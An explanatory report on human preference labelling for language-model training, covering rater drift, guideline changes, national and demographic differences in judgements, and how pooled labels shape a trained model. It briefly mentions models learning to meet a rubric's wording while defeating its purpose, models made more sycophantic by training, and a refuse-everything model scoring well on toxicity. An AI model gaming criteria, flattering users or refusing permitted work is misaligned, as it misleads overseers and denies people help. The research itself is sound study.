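In a 2026 study of antithesis in research papers, two annotators labelled examples, and each unknowingly labelled 80 of them twice. The first annotator gave the same label both times on 61 of the 80, and the second on 67. The first changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying" to something else, which suggests that this annotator was inconsistent but that their standard didn't drift. The second called 5.6% of examples from 2026 papers annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a batch labelled on a different day.

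There are too few repeated items to confirm that jump. A rise of 4.4 percentage points would produce only three or four net changes in 80 items, even if every repeat fell on the later day, and the second annotator made two. The study presented examples in random order, so a shift in an annotator's standard affects all types of example about equally. Comparisons between types are therefore more reliable than the absolute rates.

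After a longer gap, a rater may draw the line between categories in a different place. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (2026), one person divided narrative texts into parts and labelled them in runs that were months apart. The divisions matched better across runs than the labels did. The person often started the same label one segment earlier or later than before, up to 2.5 times as often as chance would predict. Similarly, a rater could keep the same idea of rudeness but need to see more of it before marking a response as rude. The strain that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe may also change a rater's standard.

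### When new outputs change the criteria

People also revise their standards because of what they are grading. Shankar and colleagues named this "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). Nine people with programming experience used a tool called EvalGen to set criteria for a model's outputs and grade the outputs. One task was to extract the names of people, companies and other entities from tweets.

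Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, started by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. One of these two twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not consider bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades. Those grades would have scored well on a consistency check, although they no longer matched the participant's judgement.

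Shankar and colleagues doubt that the participants would have settled on fixed criteria if they had graded for longer, because the criteria depended on the outputs, which would change with a new model or prompt. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover students' common mistakes, then regrading.

*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar revisions, with participants adding criteria for formatting and readability after they saw outputs. It raises the question of whether such changes are genuine drift or a reaction to the particular examples. A guideline based on the peculiarities of one batch may be useless for the next. In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments* (2024), some participants revised their criteria to be more precise, while others made them broader.

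These participants set their own criteria, but paid raters follow guidelines written by the developer's staff, so the findings apply most directly to those staff. Raters also see new outputs, often before the staff do, but they may have no authority to change a rule. They can ask for a ruling or interpret the old wording more broadly without saying so.

A criterion can also change in effect while its wording stays the same. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "factual accuracy", which separates good answers from bad ones differently once a model is mostly correct. A model can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. The survey proposes scoring a fixed set of reference responses periodically during training to see whether the scores change, but nobody has yet validated this measure.

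### Telling the causes apart

A developer can check whether human raters' standards are changing by hiding the same comparisons among their new work every month and seeing whether the labels change. To identify the cause of a change, the developer also needs to record which version of the guidelines each label was made under, give each rater a permanent identifier, and have old and new raters judge the same items for a period.

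| Cause | What the records should show |
|---|---|
| The developer rewrites the guidelines | Labels on fixed items change soon after the new version, at every vendor |
| Vendors interpret them differently | Fixed items get different labels at two vendors that use the same version |
| The pool changes | Old and new raters differ on the same items, while those who stay keep their earlier labels |
| Individual raters change | The same person labels fixed items differently under the same version |
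| New outputs raise new cases | Disagreements and requests for rulings cluster on new kinds of response |

The last two causes can overlap, because a rater who revises a criterion after seeing new outputs may also judge the old items differently. A developer could separate them by withholding new outputs from some raters for a few weeks. If only the raters who saw the new outputs change their labels on the fixed items, fatigue is an unlikely explanation.

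GlobalLogic's raters received new content rules in early 2025, while layoffs were shrinking the pool of raters. A simple comparison of labels from 2024 and late 2025 would mix the effects of the new rules and the layoffs. A developer that has to change both the rules and the pool can introduce the new rules first and have the existing raters judge the fixed items under them before the pool changes.

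The set of fixed items must be large enough to distinguish a real change from chance. Suppose each item gets one independent label in each period and approval falls from 64% to 55%. With 100 items, the fall is only about 1.3 times its standard error and could easily be chance. With 500, it is about 2.9 times. The items also need replacing occasionally, since raters may start to recognise them.

Public datasets rarely contain enough information to show why labels changed over time. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, they typically include the prompt, the responses and the label, and often a timestamp. Rater identifiers are included less reliably, and records of what a rater had seen before or how tasks were assigned are usually missing. Their list of what researchers can typically observe does not include the guideline version. A researcher may therefore see that labels changed in March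 without knowing whether the rules or the raters had changed.

Repeated items are scarce too, both in preference datasets and in language research generally. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) cites a count that found only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of research on language technology, reported checking whether annotators stayed consistent with themselves over time. One interviewee considered the check especially important for subjective tasks, because "your understanding of the construct will change" during the work. Better records are possible, since the image dataset preserves the order and timing of each worker's answers and the Setswana dataset timestamps every label, but neither contains preference labels.

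### Corrections and unnoticed shifts

A change in the labels is a correction when someone responsible for the standard decides that the old rule was wrong, gives a reason and deals with the labels made under the old rule. Meta decided that its old rule was wrong and gave a reason, but there is no public evidence on whether it dealt with the old labels. The change in the pool example is an unnoticed shift if the vendor recruited for reasons unrelated to the standard and nobody checked the effect on approval. It could be a correction if the developer had decided that its old pool represented users badly.

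It is harder to classify the participants who began to accept outputs in which most, rather than all, entities were proper nouns. They may have realised that their first rule was needlessly strict, or they may have grown used to the model's mistakes. A developer could ask people who have not seen the outputs to judge both versions of the rule against the purpose of the task. If these people prefer the stricter version, familiarity has probably lowered the participants' standard.

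Gemini's new rule is plausibly justified because a translator or teacher may need to quote offensive language. But that justification depends on the purpose of the request, which raters may not know. Labels that allow every repetition would then be more permissive than a policy that allows repetition only when it is useful.

### Training on old and new labels together

Standard training treats labels from different periods as evidence about one unchanging set of scores. Suppose raters made 10,000 comparisons under an old rule and preferred the cautious response 90% of the time, then made 5,000 under a new rule and preferred it only 30% of the time. In the combined data, cautious responses win 70% of comparisons, so the reward model scores them about 0.85 higher than the alternatives. Training on the new labels alone would score them about 0.85 lower, so combining the labels makes the model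 keep the old preference after the developer has changed the rule.

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapt direct preference optimisation to give older labels less weight. They let the score in the Bradley–Terry formula depend on time and multiply each label's contribution to training by

γ^(T − t − 1)

Here t is the period in which the rater made the label, T is the current period, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The most recent labels, with t = T − 1, have full weight, and each additional period back multiplies the weight by γ.

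In the example, suppose the new labels all come from the latest period and the old ones from ten periods earlier. With γ = 0.9, each old label keeps about 35% of its weight, and cautious responses still win 55% of the weighted comparisons. With γ = 0.8, each old label keeps about 11%, and the share falls to 41%, so the new preference wins. But if γ is too small, old labels that are still valid get too little weight.

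Son and colleagues found that their method clearly outperformed standard training when preferences changed, and matched it when preferences stayed the same. They simulated the changes, for example by labelling older data with one reward model and newer data with another. Their experiments therefore had a known change and a clear target, which a developer working with real raters may not have.

The method also assumes that the latest preferences are the ones to follow, which is reasonable when the standard changed to correct a mistake. But if the latest labels come from tired raters or an accidentally skewed pool, giving them more weight makes the model worse. Even after a deliberate change, a label's age is a crude guide to whether it still applies, because a new rule on slurs doesn't affect old labels on whether an explanation of photosynthesis is clear. If each version of the guidelines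 is dated, a developer can find the labels that the new rule affects, have raters judge those comparisons again, and keep the rest at full weight.

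## How judgements differ between countries and social groups

Replacing one group of raters with another changes the labels only if the two groups would judge the same responses differently. Vendors recruit in dozens of countries, so it makes sense to compare judgements by nationality. Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to score social media comments from 0 (not offensive at all) to 4 (extremely offensive). The average score was above 1.2 in Egypt and Brazil but below 0.6 in China.

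### What a gap between countries can mean

People in Egypt and China may have different values, but the gap could also have other causes, including language. All the comments were in English, and participants only had to report that they read and wrote it well. *D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same data, found that people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania chose the answer "I do not understand this message" about 6% of the time, compared with 2% to 4% elsewhere. Americans and Australians are unlikely to have understood English less well than everyone else, so some raters in other regions may have guessed instead of admitting that they were unsure.

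Raters also need local knowledge. One comment mocked supporters of Donald Trump, and a rater who doesn't follow American politics might not see whom it was insulting. People use rating scales differently too. Some save the highest score for threats, while others give it to any comment with a swear word.

Raters' familiarity with AI may affect how they judge chatbots. A warm reply may seem normal to a regular user but intrusive to someone else. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026), a survey in seven countries about using AI for emotional support, found that people in the UK and the US trusted and used it more than people in Germany, France, Spain, Italy and the Netherlands.

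The last explanation is the vendor or recruitment panel. More than two thirds of the Chinese participants were aged 30 to 50, compared with less than half in every other country, and Davani and colleagues accept that this may partly explain China's low scores. In commercial work, the vendor's managers also matter. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that project managers and clients often decide which values the labels should prioritise. If each country has its own vendor, differences between managers may look like differences between countries.

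Researchers can design studies to separate many of these explanations. Recruiting through two vendors in each country shows how much the vendor matters. Randomly assigning bilingual raters to work in one of their languages isolates the effect of language. Asking raters to choose between two responses removes much of the effect of differences in how they use the rating scale, because someone who gives low scores to everything still has to pick one. Researchers can test the effect of familiarity with AI by comparing regular and occasional users within the same country.

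*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) tested the influence of story and culture separately in a survey about the morals of stories. Each moral either matched the story or did not, and either matched the reader's culture or did not. In every condition, readers preferred morals written by language models to those written by people, so this preference did not depend on culture.

To detect the effect of local knowledge, a researcher could have raters from two countries judge the offensiveness of comments from both. These invented averages show what such a study might find:

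| | American comments | Indian comments |
|---|---|---|
| American raters | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Indian raters | 1.3 | 1.8 |

In a study with only American comments, Indian raters would appear more lenient than American raters because they would score 0.2 lower. Across both American and Indian comments, they score 0.3 higher on average, which could reflect stricter values or a habit of using higher numbers. The gap between the two groups is 0.5 below that average on American comments and 0.5 above it on Indian ones, which suggests that language or local knowledge also affects the scores. Researchers would have to measure values directly to find out whether they explain the average difference of 0.3.

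### Offensiveness and moral attitudes

Davani and colleagues measured participants' values, though all the comments they used came from English-language sources. Each participant judged 40 comments, and the researchers removed anyone who failed a check with plainly inoffensive comments. Participants then answered 36 questions about six moral concerns, including Care (avoiding harm to others) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination).

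Average scores ranged from 0.80 in Oceania and in the group of countries around China to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Of the 28 pairs of regions, 25 differed significantly, and regional differences remained after the researchers allowed for age, gender or social status. Among the half of participants who received a definition of "extremely offensive", the regions differed somewhat less but still differed, so different readings of the term are at most part of the explanation.

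Care and Purity accounted for a small part of the regional differences. Within countries, a person whose Care score was one point above the national average, on a scale from 1 to 5, rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. For Purity, the increase was 0.05. Countries' average Care and Purity scores had no statistically significant effect, and the researchers concluded that individual values matter more. This conclusion is less secure for Care, because the estimated effect of the national average was larger than the individual effect, at 0.27, but much less certain with only 21 countries.

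Moral attitudes leave most of the variation in scores unexplained. The researchers attributed 39.5% of the variation to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Even if Care scores within a country had a standard deviation of a full point, an effect of 0.14 would explain only about 3% of the variation between individuals. A questionnaire on moral values therefore provides some information beyond a rater's nationality, but it predicts that person's judgements poorly.

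Including or excluding one unusual pool of raters can also change a global conclusion. Countries culturally more similar to the United States gave significantly lower scores when China was excluded, but the link was not significant when China was included.

### Why one rater cannot stand for a country

On those figures, two people from different regions would typically differ in overall strictness only about 4% more than two people from the same country. Agreement scores in D3CODE, corrected for chance, are similarly close, at 0.09 to 0.14 for raters from the same region and 0.09 to 0.11 for raters from different regions. Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026), in *The Ghost Annotator*, calculated that the roughly 32 raters per comment were unanimous on only 0.5% of comments. On about 60%, no score had a majority. Davani and colleagues had deliberately chosen many divisive comments, so people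 would agree more on ordinary ones.

A few raters therefore make an unreliable national panel. If a researcher averages n randomly chosen raters from each country, the share of the variation between those averages that reflects the countries, and not the particular raters, is

V_b / (V_b + V_w / n)

Here V_b is the variation between countries, including regions (3.6), and V_w is the variation between people within a country (39.5). With one rater per country, the share is 8%. About 44 raters per country would raise it to 80%, but only if they were a random sample of the population, which a vendor's recruits are not.

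The same caution applies when regions seem to disagree about whether a comment is offensive. D3CODE lists a comment about transgender athletes that most raters found offensive in North America and Latin America, but not in Western Europe or sub-Saharan Africa. Each comment had only about four raters per region. If 60% of people everywhere found a comment offensive, most members of a random panel of three would still find it inoffensive 35% of the time. About three of eight regions would then appear to disagree with the rest, even though opinion was the same in all eight.

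Age, gender, race and education are weak predictors of an individual rater's judgements. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model to predict how individual raters would label texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. Adding these four characteristics improved the predictions slightly, but adding an arbitrary ID number for each rater improved them much more. The characteristics gave almost no help with raters the model had not seen before. They had mainly helped with raters whose combination of traits was unique and therefore identified them individually. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on rater disagreement, warns against the ecological fallacy, which is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

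Some reported group differences may be statistical artefacts. *Who and What?* (Maurer, Linde and Lapesa, 2026) reanalysed datasets of harmful language with a model that accounted for how strict or lenient each rater was overall. In the two datasets analysed in full, no background characteristic or attitude had a clear effect of its own. An earlier analysis of one of these datasets, which did not account for individual strictness, had found such effects. That dataset's 13,036 labels come from only 262 people, which limits the evidence it provides about characteristics such as age or gender. The reanalysis used a method that pushes small effects towards zero, so weak differences could still exist.

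Their results also show that an average can hide differences between groups. In the same dataset, age had no clear effect overall, but older raters reacted more strongly than younger ones to the number of hateful words in a comment. Orlikowski and colleagues note that earlier studies found the largest group effects when the content concerned the group, as when LGBTQ raters judge homophobic comments. If two groups differ by 30 percentage points on 5% of prompts and agree on the rest, the average difference is only 1.5 points, and a developer who looked only at the average would miss the large disagreement on those prompts.

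### What people ask chatbots, and which they prefer

The PRISM dataset records how 1,500 people born in 75 countries chose between chatbot answers, which is a different task from judging whether a comment is offensive. Kirk and colleagues recruited them through Prolific in late 2023, including samples of about 300 people each in the UK and the US that roughly matched the census for age, gender and ethnicity. The rest joined through studies in 33 other countries. All participants spoke English, and as a group they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

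Each person was asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that reflected their values and two on a controversial topic in their community. They wrote their own prompts and scored answers from up to four of 21 models, which were instructed to answer in 50 words or fewer. Participants broadly agreed that factual and helpful answers were important, with average ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed much more about whether a model should share their values, which had an average rating of 54 and a wide spread.

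Background had some influence on what people discussed. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more than people from any other region. About 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Still, people of different backgrounds often asked much the same thing. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious participants asked whether God exists.

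In PRISM, preferences between models varied by region. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama-7B ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia, Mistral-7B seven places higher in Africa and PaLM 2 four places lower in the US. Some of this variation may be noise, because the ranking also changed considerably between random samples of 100 people. The topics people raised may also have contributed, since a model that handles controversy well will do better wherever people raise more controversial subjects. The researchers balanced the three types of conversation but not the questions within them, and only one person rated the answers to each prompt. PRISM therefore can't show whether people in Asia and Africa would rank the same answers differently.

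American participants picked even the most popular model at most 45% of the time when they saw it beside three others chosen at random.

This variety made little difference to training in the PRISM-X follow-up. Kirk and colleagues trained one model on everyone's pooled preferences and another that adapted to each participant. When 530 of the original participants tried both without knowing which was which, they liked the personalised model only marginally more. Most people may want similar things from a chatbot, and the answers participants compared in 2023 may also have been too alike to reveal differences in their preferences.

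### When every answer expresses the same values

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) found evidence for the second explanation in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. They first surveyed about 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The polling company YouGov matched each sample to the national population. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for productivity tips or help talking to a parent, and chose among four answers to each. One was a model's default answer. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, one at each end of a scale and one in the middle.

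Most of the prompts used one of two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular and rational ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress individual autonomy.

People within each country differed widely on both scales, but the five countries looked much alike. In the original survey, which asks about subjects such as God and abortion, these scales show large differences between countries. Zhang and colleagues suggest that everyday, non-political prompts may not bring out those differences. Translation could also have affected the comparison. In India, half of the participants answered in Hindi and half in English, but they chose the language themselves, so a difference between the two groups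 could come from the people instead of the language.

Some of the spread within countries is probably noise. If the two scales had equal numbers of prompts, each participant's position on a scale was based on about seven choices, or fewer if they had picked default answers, which the main analysis excluded. People choosing at random among the other three answers would score 0.5 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.15, so scores would vary even if values played no part in the choices. But with 3,000 people per country, this noise could not hide a large difference between national averages.

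It also does not explain the models' behaviour. The researchers gave the same prompts to 21 models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now several generations old, and used GPT-4o to judge the values in their answers. In English, almost all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at or above the lowest model scores on both scales. In Hindi, some models' scores moved towards traditional and survival values.

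This uniformity limits which preferences raters can express. Someone who is grieving may want an answer that refers to their faith, but if all four answers on the screen are secular, the label cannot record that preference, whatever country the rater lives in. When the researchers drew four answers from a model in the usual way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer. The share rose to 60% when they asked the model for four answers representing diverse values.

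The difference also affected training. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to label answers to PRISM prompts as a person with one fixed set of values would. None of four training methods reliably taught a model those values from PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models. With the deliberately varied answers, the three methods that changed the model itself produced models that expressed the target values more strongly than the original model in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. Because the labels came from GPT-4o, the experiment tested whether the answers allowed a model to learn different values, not whether real raters would choose consistently enough to teach them.

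The researchers then used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset. They hired 3,603 raters in the same five countries through a data-labelling platform, paid them $28 to $90 an hour, and collected 233,319 comparisons. These raters are separate from the YouGov sample and are not nationally representative, although the dataset includes a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so other researchers can compare their choices, which is not possible with PRISM.

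### Many countries, but not the users

A pool of raters can cover many countries and still represent a model's users badly. Suppose half of the users live in India, where 70% prefer detailed answers, and half in the United States, where 50% do, so that 60% of all users prefer detail. A vendor recruits equal numbers of raters from these two countries and 48 others, where an average of 45% prefer detail. Only 46% of the pool then prefers detail, so most raters favour the kind of answer that most users don't. A pool from just India and the United States would have represented the users more accurately, despite being less varied.

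Raters may also differ from other people in their own country. PRISM and the offensiveness study both recruited fluent English speakers from online panels. A graduate in Lagos who does rating work may have more in common with a graduate in Warsaw than with most Nigerians. Quotas and weighting can correct a sample's proportions, but only for characteristics the developer has recorded.

Kirk and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to simulate what happens when some people choose a model for everyone. They let samples of different sizes and make-up pick the model with the highest average rating, then measured how well other participants had rated that model. Smaller samples were more likely to pick a worse model. When only American men chose, other Americans tended to be less satisfied. A sample of 100 white Americans did slightly better for the population as a whole than a representative sample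 of the same size but worse for non-white participants, which a developer who checked only average satisfaction would miss.

### Whether varied raters know more

Fairness is one reason to recruit varied raters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) argues that variety also improves knowledge. Knowledge is spread among people, so a company that asks staff at every level about its weaknesses will learn more than one that asks only its directors. People with different assumptions can expose each other's blind spots. Social position also affects what people notice. Primatologists long described males as shaping social hierarchies, and recognised the active role of females only when more women entered the field.

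One objection is that some disagreements have a right answer, and that letting moral values influence the answer makes it less objective. González Barman and colleagues, following the philosopher Heather Douglas, reply that values can't be kept out entirely. For example, someone has to decide how much evidence is enough before a model recommends a medicine, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. They argue that a process can still be objective if it takes a balanced position among different values, or if its conclusions come from open discussion among varied people.

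The reply works for decisions about how much risk to accept, but not for matters of fact. In the PRISM example about South Africa's president, one answer was out of date wherever the rater lived. Suppose nine people judge such a pair by majority vote. One is South African and knows the answer, while each of the other eight has a 40% chance of choosing correctly because the old name is more familiar. The majority is right only 41% of the time. A varied pool makes it more likely that somebody will spot the error, but that person can be outvoted. The developer would do better to let the rater flag the mistake and have someone check it.

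Discussion could have the same effect, but raters usually work alone. One GlobalLogic worker also described meetings in which the more domineering rater won, which suggests that discussion doesn't guarantee an open exchange. Nor does using a varied group of raters correct biases that people share across countries. In PRISM-X, training on preferences from PRISM's international participants made models wordier and more sycophantic.

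Many prompts can lead raters to disagree about both values and facts. If a user asks whether abortion is wrong and what the law in their country allows, raters can disagree about the first question without anyone being mistaken. The second question has an answer that anyone can check, though a rater from that country is more likely to know it already.

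## What happens when conflicting judgements are combined

Two raters who disagree about whether abortion is wrong may both have read the model's answers carefully and followed the guidelines. A developer still has to combine their labels into one training signal. Standard RLHF does this automatically, so it settles the disagreement even if nobody at the company has decided whose view should count for more.

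### A lasting 60/40 split

Suppose that 60% of raters always prefer response A to response B, and 40% always prefer B. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores put A ahead by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

If the starting model writes each response half the time and the penalty strength β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by e^(0.405/0.1), or about 58. The ideal trained model then writes A about 98% of the time. If users are divided as the raters are, the 40% who want B get it in about one reply in 60.

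More labels would not help, because they would only confirm that 60% of raters prefer A. A stronger penalty would help, since with β = 1 the model would write A 60% of the time, matching the raters. But β applies to every prompt, so a response that 95% of raters reject would still appear in 5% of replies.

Without any penalty, the model always writes the answer that most raters prefer, however small the majority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that if a few raters changed sides in a near-tie, the model would switch from always writing answer A to always writing answer B.

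### How strength of feeling is lost

The majority's answer can also be worse for people on average. Suppose that, compared with B, answer A is worth 3 points more to 60% of people and 10 points less to the other 40%. The average effect of choosing A is

0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2

so B is better overall. But if each person compares the answers as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, A wins

0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−10) ≈ 57%

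of comparisons. The reward model scores A about 0.29 higher, and with β = 0.1 the trained model writes A about 95% of the time.

The minority's larger loss barely affects the labels. Someone who would lose 3 points under A already chooses B 95% of the time, so a loss of 10 points can raise that rate by at most 5 percentage points. If the minority lost only 3 points, A would win 59% of comparisons instead of 57%.

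*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Most users then have slightly less to read, but some poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

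Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank responses by their average benefit, even with unlimited data. Standard training ranks them correctly if people's departures from the average follow the same pattern for every response. That may be roughly true of small differences in taste, but not of information that is vital to a few people and useless to the rest. The researchers also note that giving less weight to extreme preferences can be an advantage, because catering to the most extreme ones could be dangerous.

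Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much benefit this can cost. They measure the benefit of each response to each person from 0 to 1, and let a number s set how reliably people choose the response that benefits them more. An alignment method's distortion is the best achievable average benefit divided by the average benefit the method delivers, in the worst case. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

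(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s))

With s = 5, the minimum distortion is about 2.5, so even the best method can deliver as little as 40% of the achievable benefit. When s is large, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice the minimum, and it can grow exponentially with s if there is a limit on how far the model may move from its starting version.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, reaches the minimum. It looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat on average in direct comparisons. But the guarantee covers averages in the worst case and doesn't protect minorities. Kim and colleagues show that when there are only two responses, Nash learning without a penalty also gives the whole outcome to the larger side.

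### Why pooled labels work like a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with more than two responses, a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons in the standard way ranks them by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each response by the average probability that it beats the others. The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a reward model that can give each response any score, conditions that real training only approximates.

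A reward model trained on conflicting judgements can rank responses differently from a majority vote. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so its average win rate is 70%. The reward model therefore scores B about 0.3 above A, although most raters prefer A to B. If the developer had left C out, A would have scored higher than B, even though nobody prefers C to B.

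This outcome may be acceptable, since B is every rater's first or second choice and A is the last choice of 40%. But the ranking of A and B now depends on which other responses the developer happened to include.

The Borda count can also reward people for misreporting their preferences. If the 60% who favour A pretend to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A wins with 60%. Contract raters rarely have a reason to do this, since they usually don't use the model they are rating or know how others will vote. Users whose feedback trains a product they rely on have more reason to misreport.

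### Majority votes and minority labels

A developer who collects several labels for each comparison can take a majority vote before training. This makes sense if every comparison has a right answer that most raters can find. On matters of taste, it makes the majority look larger than it is. In the 60/40 example, a random panel of three raters votes for A 65% of the time. The score gap grows from 0.405 to 0.61, and with β = 0.1 the model writes A 99.8% of the time.

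Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that the right way to handle disagreement depends on the task. If raters count how often a name appears in a document, disagreement is a mistake to correct. If they judge whether a remark is sexist, they have to draw on their own experience, and the disagreement is worth keeping. Forcing agreement on such questions can make the labels useless. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a research team that defined television violence so strictly that its labellers agreed well but put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

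In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for acceptable answers that would be discarded by a rule that picks only one winner. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge responses to 107 prompts on local subjects. Three people judged each prompt and could accept any number of its three responses. For 79% of prompts, at least two responses had majority support. Their example is the date of Malaysia's independence, which can be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

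The 79% figure is weak evidence of different cultural perspectives, though, because participants accepted 65% of all responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two responses with majority support. The study does show that people often find several answers acceptable, which raters cannot record when they must choose one of two responses.

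A developer can train on every label instead of settling disagreements by vote. This assumes that each label is a real judgement, but Kraus and Kroll object that some are always slips or misunderstandings. Training on every label also does less for minority judgements than it seems to. The model in the 60/40 example was trained this way and still wrote A 98% of the time.

### An experiment with 1,095 raters

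In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared several of these rules in actual training. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific. Each person rated five responses on five qualities: toxicity, stereotypical bias, sensitivity, helpfulness and emotional awareness (how well the response recognised the user's feelings). This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses. All the prompts concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety filters, which was sometimes instructed to answer as, for example, someone who believes in patriarchy. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale, and their ratings differed 85% of the time.

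Some groups rated differently from others, after allowing for the other characteristics:

| Group | Compared with | Difference in the odds of a higher rating |
|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | 18% lower for toxicity, 21% lower for stereotypical bias |
| Conservatives | Liberals | 28% higher for sensitivity, 27% higher for emotional awareness |
| Black participants | White participants | 58% higher for sensitivity, 44% higher for emotional awareness |
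| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | 41% lower for helpfulness |

These are differences in odds, so they look larger than the differences in people's answers. If 50% of women called a response toxic, 18% lower odds for men would mean that about 45% of men did. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any of the five qualities. People within each group also disagreed considerably, with a Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity of only 0.33 to 0.44.

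Ali and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train seven small models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. Training on women's ratings produced toxicity scores 0.035 lower than training on men's. Emotional awareness scores were 0.049 higher after training on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and 0.046 higher after training on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'.

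These differences show that raters' backgrounds can affect a model, but not that one group's labels are better. Conservative and Black participants may have rated the original responses as more emotionally aware than GPT-4o-mini would have. The researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's scores with those of two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement, but this doesn't show whether the participants would have preferred the resulting models.

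In another experiment, they combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and measured how far each version lowered a model's toxicity score:

| Rule | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous items | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority voting did, and Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. However, keeping every rating also supplied more training data, with 5,475 ratings compared with at most 1,761 under the other rules. Items on which all raters agreed made up only about 15% of the total, which may explain why training on them produced a poor result.

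Averaging did almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also reduces each item to one rating. The problem may therefore lie with majority voting on a five-option scale. Three raters often pick three different options, and the researchers broke such ties at random, which would explain why the majority rating did barely better than a single rater's. Three raters choosing between two responses can't tie, so the 53% figure may not apply to preference labels.

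The number of options on the scale mattered too. When every rating was kept, the five-point scale reduced toxicity 22% more than a two-point version of the same ratings.

Low toxicity is also a poor measure of whether a model represents its raters, because a model that refused every request would score very well on it. The researchers did not measure helpfulness after training. Their results come from small, uncensored models answering questions about gender, and may not carry over to a large commercial assistant.

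### Giving more weight to minorities

Other rules aim to preserve or limit conflict between groups. The table applies them to the earlier example, in which 60% of people gain 3 points from A and 40% lose 10. The last two rules need information that comparison labels don't contain, such as which group each person belongs to.

| Rule | Who gets A | Average gain over always writing B |
|---|---|---|
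| Standard training with β = 0.1 | Everyone, 95% of the time | −2.1 |
| Match the raters' proportions | Everyone, 60% of the time | −1.3 |
| Protect the worst-off group | Nobody | 0 |
| Adapt to each user | Only the 60% who gain | +1.8 |

Matching the proportions of people's preferences satisfies fewer people than always giving the majority's answer, though it seems fair. If 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a model that writes A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives users the answer they prefer 52% of the time, compared with 60% if it always writes A. Matching is also appropriate only if every preference deserves a share. If 40% of raters mistake a false answer for a true one, the model should not write it in 40% of replies.

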